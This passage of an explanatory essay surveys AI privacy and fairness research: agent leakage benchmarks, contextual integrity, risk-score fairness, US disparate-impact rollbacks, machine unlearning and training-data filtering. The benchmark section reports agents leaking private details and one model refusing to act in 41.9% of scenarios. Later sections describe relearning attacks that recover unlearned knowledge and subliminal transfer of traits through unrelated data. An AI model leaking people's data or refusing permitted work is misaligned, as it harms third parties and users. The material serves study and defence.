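| Test | Agents or models | Task success | Leakage |
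|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | 15 | 43.6–96.6% | 13.7–98.3% of scenarios |
| AgentCIScope | 12 | 93.8–99.3% | 32.5–94.4% of tasks |
| PrivacyBench | 6 | 84.6–97.0% (average score) | 10.5–31.9% of tasks |

AgentCIBench and AgentCIScope kept only cases that had already made some other agent leak, and PrivacyBench placed sensitive facts next to useful ones. Their leak rates therefore don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, but they show that success at a task is a poor guide to whether an agent leaks. In PrivacyBench, at least 85% of each model's leaks happened on tasks it completed. In AgentCIBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate and leaked the most. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can be useful and still leak fairly rarely. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but partly because it refused to act in 41.9%.

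More capable models don't reliably leak less. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more often than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in AgentCIScope (94.4% against 79.3%), but less often in PrivacyBench (10.5% against 16.6%). The software around a model also affects how often it leaks. In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one agent program and 43.6% in another.

The agents in AgentCIScope leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but credit card information only 17.1%. We would expect roughly this pattern if they treated some types of information as secret regardless of context, an approach Nissenbaum rejects.

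Models often recognize an inappropriate flow when asked about it. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) pairs each of 1,026 images with one situation in which sharing it is appropriate and one in which it isn't. GPT-4o judged 96% of short descriptions of these situations correctly, but when it acted as an agent, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4% of the inappropriate cases. Larger models weren't always better judges. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL judged 95.3% of the short descriptions correctly, while a 30-billion-parameter version judged 82.9% correctly.

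Some of the recorded leaks are debatable. In one AgentCIBench run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora a message with what remained. It sent all 12 items, and the test counted the ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner as leaks. A careful human assistant would probably have left them out, but the request could be read as asking for the whole list. In AgentCIScope, an agent told a hiring manager about an applicant's criminal record after the user asked it to include anything that affected where a candidate stood. The applicant's background check was still pending, so the record arguably affected the applicant's standing. Guo and colleagues count it as a leak because the manager was entitled to a summary of the application's status but not to the background check.

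### Planning the flows before acting

Models seem to know more about appropriate sharing than they apply, so one remedy is to make them think about the recipient first. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. Leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the scenarios that the models attempted, and task success rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also had a separate model remove sensitive items from finished messages without knowing the task. This reduced leakage too, but task success fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also deleted things the recipient needed. In PrivacyBench, a general instruction to preserve privacy changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points.

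Staab and colleagues' method, PrivacyFlow, makes the agent plan its disclosures in several steps:

1. Rate how sensitive the requested information is, and check whether it would move from one setting to another.
2. Draft a plan. For each piece of information, record whom it is about, where it came from, why someone collected it, and who would receive it.
3. Predict what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with what they already know.
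4. Compare each flow with the norms of the setting the information came from.
5. Carry out the plan, revise it, block it or ask the user.

Step 3 exists because a message can reveal a fact without stating it. In an earlier trial, an agent wrote a meeting agenda that was received by a manager under confidential audit. The agenda didn't mention the audit, but its references to "remediation actions" and departures from a procedure were enough for the manager to work out that there was one.

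With PrivacyFlow, the share of sequences without a leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, while the average task score fell only from 0.970 to 0.942. DeepSeek V3.2 improved more, from 14.6% to 69.8%, but its task score fell from 0.902 to 0.716. Most of the new failures with Gemini 3.8 Flash were incomplete actions, such as messages missing a necessary detail, and few occurred on tasks where PrivacyFlow had prevented a leak. Better planning could therefore recover some of the lost usefulness without weakening privacy.

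Asking the user can resolve doubtful cases, but GPT-5.4 asked on 89.4% of tasks. If approved disclosures count as acceptable, 98.2% of its sequences had no leak and an average task score of at least 0.5, compared with 69.9% if they don't. But another AI model played the user, and it readily approved most plans. A real person who had to answer that many questions might do the same, and then the approvals would provide little protection.

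### Norms that conflict, change or do harm

People in the same situation may disagree about which context they are in. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, considers the proposal that a search engine is like a public library, which keeps its readers' histories confidential. Google could answer that its users are customers, and advertisers might describe the context differently. The library comparison could also work against privacy, because libraries ask for identification before they lend books. Diamantis expects such disputes to favor companies, which can afford better lawyers than the people who sue them.

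Diamantis also objects that contextual integrity has almost no clear violations, because a judge would first have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and other values, with no ranking among them. A company that hides what it does with data plainly breaks a rule that requires consent. But Diamantis acknowledges that such a rule also lets companies do nearly anything they mention in terms of service that nobody reads. Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory would do better.

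Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. Yet some norms mostly serve the powerful. One of her examples is the norm against asking coworkers about their salaries. An assistant that respected this norm would avoid embarrassment, but it could help an employer hide unequal pay. Elizabeth O'Neill has proposed extending Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, to values other than privacy. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) objects that the approach's conservatism is a problem when technology reinforces old injustices. O'Neill replies that the approach has ways to balance caution with the need for change. In Nissenbaum's version, a new practice can displace an old norm if it better serves the people affected, wider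 values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Pay transparency might pass this test, but someone has to make the comparison and defend the result.

Norms can also shift too slowly for anyone to object. Diamantis describes a company that expands its use of data in small steps, each of which becomes normal before the next. Nissenbaum now says that people can judge a flow directly by the interests, values and purposes involved, without comparing it to an earlier practice. This would let them criticize a norm that had already shifted, but it wouldn't alert them to the shift.

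Tests of AI agents mostly skip this evaluation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier works on language models and found that most reduced contextual integrity to sharing as little as possible, protecting sensitive types of data or obeying the law. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The 2026 tests are similarly limited, because three simulated people and a privacy law can indicate what is customary or legal but not whether the custom is good.

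### Judgment without a guarantee

A fixed rule can hold every time, whereas an agent that judges each case will sometimes get it wrong. Claude Opus 5, which leaked least of the agents in AgentCIScope, leaked on 32.5% of tasks in a single run, and on 46.0% of tasks it leaked at least once in five runs. Small error rates add up over a series of tasks. If an agent leaks on 10.5% of tasks and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of completing six tasks without a leak. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had that error rate in PrivacyBench, completed 52.9% of sequences without a leak. Differential privacy also weakens with repeated use, but its definition limits how much.

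One response is to use judgment to decide what may flow and a fixed mechanism, such as label tracking, to enforce the decision. Such a mechanism could enforce the list of approved information that PrivacyFlow produces, which the agent now receives only as guidance and can ignore. But enforcing the list would probably not have helped much. Staab and colleagues traced 200 of the remaining leaks by Gemini 3.8 Flash to the earliest step that went wrong. In 90% of cases, the error was in the initial rating of sensitivity or in the plan, so enforcement would have carried out the wrong decision.

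## The view that outcomes should be limited instead of information

A decision can use only information that everyone considers appropriate and still treat people badly. Until the 1960s, some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, although the tests never mentioned race. Some researchers conclude that decisions should be judged by what they do to people, and should be allowed to use any information that improves them.

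### When ignoring a fact hurts the people it describes

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that blindness to a protected fact can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Their main example is the COMPAS risk scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so scores that ignore sex overstate women's risk. Among people with a score of 7, more than 60% of the men reoffended, but fewer than 50% of the women. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5, and this two-point gap held across the range of scores. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 6 or more would jail the woman and release the man, although they pose about the same risk.

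Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that a court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court accepted this in 2016 because it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This example resembles the hypothetical car insurer whose prices depended more on gender once it stopped using gender.

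Leaving out information can even be a way to discriminate. A bank that wants few minority borrowers could score applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default equally often within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. The bank that lends to everyone in the north has the same flaw, and it might treat southerners better if it knew more about them.

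Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out a tension between two things many supporters of blindness want, training data that represent every group and models that ignore group membership. If group membership made no difference to the prediction, a model trained on enough white men would work equally well for everyone. Representative data matter most when group membership does carry information, which is also when ignoring it does the most damage.

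### Choosing by costs and benefits

Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected facts where they help, and then apply one cut-off to everyone. The cut-off depends on what is at stake. Suppose that detaining someone costs c, that preventing a crime is worth b, and that a person would commit a crime with probability r if released. Detention then has an expected net benefit of

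$$rb-c,$$

which is positive when r is greater than c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cut-off is 50%. Men with a COMPAS score of 7 are above it on average, and women with the same score are below it.

When groups differ in risk, a single cut-off generally gives them different detention and error rates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose forcing these to match. They do allow different cut-offs for a stated purpose, such as making a student body more diverse for the benefit of all its members. In a longer version of the work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) criticize both rules that limit disparities and rules that limit the influence of protected characteristics, partly because of the theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues. They recommend that policymakers decide what results they want and design the system to achieve them.

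Another option is to leave the decision alone and correct its results elsewhere. The blog post *Prediction and Fairness* (jefftk, 2014) considers what happens if lenders may not ask about a trait associated with higher default rates. Suppose half of borrowers have the trait, and 20% of them default, compared with 4% of the others. Lenders who can't tell the two groups apart have to charge everyone for a default rate of 12%. This is a good deal only for people with the trait, so more of them borrow and fewer of the others do. If the share of borrowers with the trait rises to three-quarters, the default rate becomes 16% and interest rates rise again.

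jefftk would prefer to allow unrestricted prediction and reduce inequality by taxing the rich and giving to the poor. But many people who accept this argument might then abolish the restriction without securing the transfers, and jefftk doesn't consider that an improvement.

### Hiding information from employers

Field experiments have tested what happens when employers know less about applicants. Many US states and cities have "ban the box" policies, which forbid questions about criminal history on job applications. Supporters hoped these policies would help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the policies took effect. They varied whether the applicant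 had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research center that runs randomized trials, reports that employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without one. At companies that removed the question, white applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change, and received 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr think employers were using race to guess who had a record, and overestimating the real difference in conviction rates. They conclude that the policy alone is counterproductive as a way to reduce racial disparity in employment, and suggest combining it with better enforcement of discrimination law or larger tax credits for hiring people with records.

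France's public employment service tried removing names and other identifying details from résumés. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, 2015) randomly assigned participating firms to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* describes the sample as 598 job openings matched to 1,268 candidates in eight départements. Anonymity made firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, who included people from immigrant families and residents of deprived neighborhoods. Their chance of an interview fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from about 1 in 8 to about 1 in 6.

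Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms could choose whether to take part, and those that did may have been unusually favorable to minority candidates, so anonymity stopped them from favoring those candidates. Recruiters may also judge a weak point, such as a period of unemployment, more leniently when they know that the candidate comes from a disadvantaged background. If the first explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about firms that discriminate, since few of them would have volunteered.

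### Evidence that hiding information can help

The best-known evidence for blind evaluation comes from orchestras. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), studied American orchestras that began having candidates audition behind a screen. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. But their raw data show women doing worse, relative to men, in blind rounds. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because the screen attracted weaker female candidates, so they compared the same musicians in rounds with and without it. That left few cases for some comparisons, and many of the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for semifinals is that the screen lowered women's chances. In 2019, the statistician Andrew Gelman and others argued that the data are too noisy to support the 50% figure. The study is therefore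 weak evidence that screens helped women, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

Anonymous applications had more encouraging results in Gothenburg, Sweden, where Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) found that women and ethnic minorities became more likely to get interviews. Economists also disagree about banning the box. The Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that such policies helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a record. Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after the policies took effect. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since Agan and Starr measured callbacks from particular employers, while the other two studies of these policies looked at employment more broadly.

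The difference between orchestras and job applications is probably due in part to what evaluators can still observe. A jury behind a screen hears the candidate play, which is close to what the job requires, but a recruiter with an anonymous résumé has only rough clues and needs some background to interpret them.

### From employers to trained models

Some of what happened with employers would also happen with a model that had no prejudice. Suppose a criminal record lowers a person's chance of being a good employee by 20 percentage points, regardless of race, and that 30% of one racial group and 10% of another have a record. If the model is given the records, adding race doesn't make its predictions more accurate. If the designers delete the records and leave race in, the most accurate model lowers its prediction by 6 points for everyone in the first group and by 2 for everyone in the second.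 People in the first group who have no record are now worse off because the model can't distinguish them from those who do. Deleting race too would help, but the model could still partly infer it from proxies such as area.

A model could also reproduce the leniency of French recruiters. If a period of unemployment predicts poor performance less strongly for people from deprived neighborhoods, the model needs data on where they live to learn this.

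Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a regular high-school diploma or a GED, an alternative qualification. Having a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but according to J-PAL's summary, it made no difference to callbacks. A model trained on accurate conviction data would probably rely on the GED more than on race. If developers trained it on employers' past callbacks instead, it would copy the employers' mistake of ignoring the GED.

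So these experiments are a reason to check whether hiding a fact does harm, but they can't show whether it does for a given model. Developers can test this more easily than the economists could, by training the model with and without the fact and comparing its decisions on the same applicants.

### Reasons and results in American law

US law contains both approaches. Disparate treatment concerns the reasons for a decision, and therefore its inputs, while disparate impact concerns its results. The Supreme Court established disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the work. The Court held that this was illegal regardless of the company's motive. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for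 the job.

The two doctrines can conflict, because an employer who wants to avoid unequal results may start considering race. This is the main objection to disparate-impact liability in President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order calls for eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

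Agencies have since withdrawn many of their own rules:

- *Credit.* The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from the regulation on equal access to credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.
- *Transport, schools and health.* The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the health department.
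- *Consumer protection.* The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. People who sue must show that the practice directly caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. In October, the EEOC was preparing to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports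 that the EEOC also voted 2–1 on October 28 to rescind its 2012 guidance, which had cautioned employers against considering criminal records.

None of this repeals the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the Justice Department's opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue under federal law, and many states have their own laws. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group also sued over the credit rule on October 29, in the second case against it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

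Under the new rule, the bank that lends only in the north would not violate the federal credit regulation merely because its loan rates are 80% and 20%. It could still be liable if it chose area as a stand-in for group. If the loans were mortgages, the difference in rates might still make it liable, because disparate-impact liability remained under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to an analysis on Mondaq written when the bureau finished the rule.

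### Sensitive data in the European Union

European discrimination law also covers neutral rules that put a group at a disadvantage without good justification. To find such rules, a developer usually has to know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems. The Act treats the audit and the decision as different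 uses, so a bank could give its auditors data on ethnicity while keeping the same data out of its lending model.

### What better totals leave out

A man detained under a risk score that uses sex can object that a woman with the same criminal history would have gone free, and that he can't change his sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that ignoring sex is unfair to the woman, because the court would then detain her at a lower risk than it tolerates in men. The two sides disagree about whether people count as alike when they have the same record or when they have the same risk, and recidivism data can't settle that.

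The case for prediction is harder to accept when the trait is race. jefftk imagines that race still helps to predict default after lenders have considered income, age, job and everything else they can observe. Race probably isn't the cause, but the real causes may be too hard to measure. The argument for unrestricted prediction then implies that lenders should charge some people more because of their race. jefftk is otherwise inclined to accept the argument, but thinks this "doesn't seem right at all". A person can reasonably object to being judged this way even if the policy lowers the average interest rate and transfers make up for the extra they pay. But people seem to object much less when car insurers charge men more, so the objection may depend on a group's history and present disadvantages as well as on the use of a trait nobody chose.

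A rule about outcomes also needs an agreed measure of the outcome. Courts usually can't observe who reoffends, only whom the police arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that Black and white people who commit the same offense are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting violent crime instead, where researchers think this bias is smaller, but say the problem has no easy solution. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

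Even with perfect data, someone has to set the cut-off. If preventing a crime is worth four times the harm of detention instead of twice, the cut-off falls from a 50% risk to 25%. Many women with a score of 7 would then be above it, and using the blind score would wrong women with lower scores instead. People who disagree about how bad a month in jail is will disagree about whom to detain, and a rule that specifies only what the court must ignore lets them postpone that disagreement.

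## Whether a system can be kept from knowing a fact

A judge told to ignore a defendant's sex still knows it, but software designers can try to keep a fact out of a system entirely. A program can't be influenced by an input it never receives, and a model can't have memorized a patient's record that wasn't in its training data. This helps only if designers can actually withhold the fact, or remove it later, and if the system can't infer it from other information.

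### What unlearning means

Under European data protection law, people can demand that a company delete their personal data. Many researchers think this right also covers models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute it. The obvious way to comply is to delete the person's records and train a new model from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard" for unlearning (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Retraining for every request is far too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

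Training involves random choices, so retraining could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Let A be the training procedure, D the data, x the record to delete and U the unlearning procedure. One way to define "indistinguishable" is to require

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in S]$$

for every set S of possible models, and to require the same with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0, unlearning is exact.

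The unlearning condition is nearly the formula for differential privacy. But differential privacy limits every record's influence on the original model, while unlearning allows a record any amount of influence until someone asks for its deletion. A differentially private model therefore meets the unlearning condition for one record even if the company does nothing in response to the request. The guarantee weakens as more people ask for deletion, just as differential privacy protects groups less than individuals.

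The condition concerns how a model was trained, so nobody can check it by looking at one finished model. Training with or without the record could in principle produce the same parameters. Noninterference likewise can't be checked by looking at one run of a program.

### Retraining only part of a system

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a method that achieves exact unlearning without retraining everything:

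1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information flow between the models.
3. To answer a question, ask every model and combine the answers.
4. To delete a record, remove it from its shard and retrain that shard's model.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining one model on 5% of the data. The other 19 models never depended on the record, so they can stay as they are. The method also divides each shard into slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. If the record is in the seventh slice, retraining can start from the copy saved just before that slice was added.

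For classification, the models can vote. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies the method to models that estimate counts and totals. Voting makes no sense there, so it adds up the models' answers instead.

The savings shrink when a company handles many requests together. If 20 requests fall at random among 20 shards, they affect about 13 shards on average, and 100 requests affect nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a small part of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models. Bogen and colleagues add that such methods need special training from the start, so a company can't apply them to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

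### Data, knowledge and output

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to forget their phone number. They might mean any of these:

- *Deleting data.* No training document that contained the number has any influence on the model.
- *Deleting knowledge.* The model contains no information about the number, wherever it might have come from.
- *Suppressing output.* The chatbot doesn't state the number, whatever it knows.

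Bogen and colleagues argue that people often confuse deleting data with suppressing output. A model might produce a phone number even after a company has deleted every document containing it, because the model has learned how phone numbers work. A filter could block the number but would leave the training data and the model unchanged, so it might not satisfy a law that requires deletion.

A system may also need to know a fact in order to hide it. An output filter that keeps pictures of Spiderman from users has to recognize him, so some part of the system must have learned what he looks like. The secret-keeping AI may likewise know its password.

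It is often unclear which data to delete. A company could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. If it also removed everything about spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue, the model would lose much that nobody had asked to remove. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw him, because he also appears in people's personal photographs.

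### Tests of whether knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of deleting knowledge. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let θ be the model's parameters, or weights. Unlearning U removes the answer completely if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

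If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition is meant for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They used several unlearning methods to try to remove sets of facts from language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model lightly on some of the facts and tested it on others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. If the model got better at the facts it was not retrained on, it must still have contained them after unlearning.

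For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for every tested method that did little damage to other knowledge. The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model got 60% on a four-choice quiz, 88% of that would be about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would still have roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

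The result shows that most of the information had been hidden, but a failed attempt to recover it would not have proved that it was gone, because a better attack might have found it. Deeb and Roger also warn against testing unlearning on invented facts that the model was taught just beforehand. Their results suggest that such tests can make a method look more robust than it is on facts from the original training.

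*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes unlearning's lack of robustness as a critical problem, and notes that further training can undo unlearning even when the tasks are unrelated. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods that intervene only while the model is running, and leave its weights unchanged, may suppress what the model says without changing what it represents internally.

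### Filtering the data before training

It may be easier to prevent a model from learning something than to remove the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming for models that knew little about an area of biology used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A more selective version used a small language model to choose which of the flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

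The filtered models did about as well as an ordinary model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

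However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt included a passage containing them. Filtering keeps a fact out of the weights, but a user or search tool can still supply it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject, hoping to make the models harder to correct. This gave no clear benefit, and sometimes the models did better on the tests, possibly because the false documents still familiarized them with the subject.

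Removing whole documents can be crude, because an otherwise useful page may contain a stray paragraph on a forbidden subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from French phrases in a few of its English training documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless test subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

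They measured the effect by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used when individual tokens were filtered, and about 1/30 when whole documents were. The model with filtered tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models. The filtered models were also better than an ordinary one at learning to refuse medical questions, despite knowing less about medicine.

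### The best results of 2026

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering to limit a model's medical knowledge. At regular intervals during the original training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the filtered-out documents. They tested this in models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters.

The table gives their results for the largest size. Loss measures how little probability a model assigns to the right answers, so a higher loss is worse. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in further training before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

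| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

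Unlearning looked best on the medical questions, but the unlearned model caught up almost as quickly as one with filtering alone. The model with suppression during training needed about 20 times as much text to catch up. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest models.

Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. This is hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which probably depends partly on learning how such articles are written, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. At the end of the longest test, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

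Other researchers keep the knowledge but put it in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained it so that text on each sensitive subject mainly changed that subject's module. A company could then run the model with its virology module for a vaccine laboratory and without it for everyone else. This method needs one training run instead of several on filtered data, and its results were close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

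Removing modules worked better than filtering when some of the training data had no subject labels. In one test, half the data was unlabeled. On the subjects to be removed, the filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the models with modules removed performed as well as one that had completed 60%. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialized in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes that module too. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

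Filtering training data works better in some cases than in others. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied specialized models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing one class of proteins from the data made the models moderately worse at tasks involving that class, but further training with modest resources restored their performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. This is probably because a subject such as medicine has its own vocabulary, while a behavior such as flattery can appear in text about anything.

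### Working out what the data leave out

Suppose a company deletes every document that gives Ada's year of birth, but keeps one that mentions Ada was 27 when Byron was born and another that mentions Byron turned 30 in 2020. A model retrained on the remaining documents meets the definition of unlearning exactly, but anyone who combines the two documents can conclude that Ada was born in 1962 or 1963.

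Language models can sometimes combine separate training documents in this way. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city labeled only by a code. No document named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it. This worked unreliably, especially in smaller models. To block such inferences, a filter would also have to remove facts that are harmless on their own, and someone would have to notice which combinations reveal the withheld fact.

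Rathi and Radford faced a similar problem when they filtered tokens. In one version of their method, the model could read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. They note that a model might still learn something about these words from reading them in context. In the other version, they replaced each medical word with a blank marker, which removes the word completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

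A model can also infer a fact about someone from facts about other people. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains a model without one person's data but keeps data on many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and some demographic details, and the model correctly infers something about their health. The deletion worked as defined, because the person's own records did not influence the model. The inference comes from a general pattern, like the link between smoking and cancer that raised Mary's insurance premiums.

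The clues can be facts that people don't think of as personal. For example, a remark about a particular traffic junction can reveal the city where a person lives. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models ordinary Reddit comments. The best model's first guess about traits such as a writer's location, income or sex was right about 85% of the time. If the law forbids a lender from considering an applicant's sex, deleting that field from the application will do little good when a capable model also reads a letter from the applicant.

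Deletion still helps keep a model ignorant, although these inferences make it less effective. A guess that is right 85% of the time is wrong for about one person in seven, and the model usually can't reconstruct an exact phone number from general patterns. Whether this is enough depends on the rule's purpose. A person who wants their data out of a commercial product may be satisfied, but a person who wants to hide a diagnosis from an insurer probably won't be.

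### Traits in unrelated-looking data

A filter that looks for a subject assumes that harmful data will mention it. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues began in 2025, casts doubt on this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. Give a language model, the teacher, a trait through its instructions, such as an obsession with cats.
2. Have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers.
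3. Train a second model, the student, on these numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

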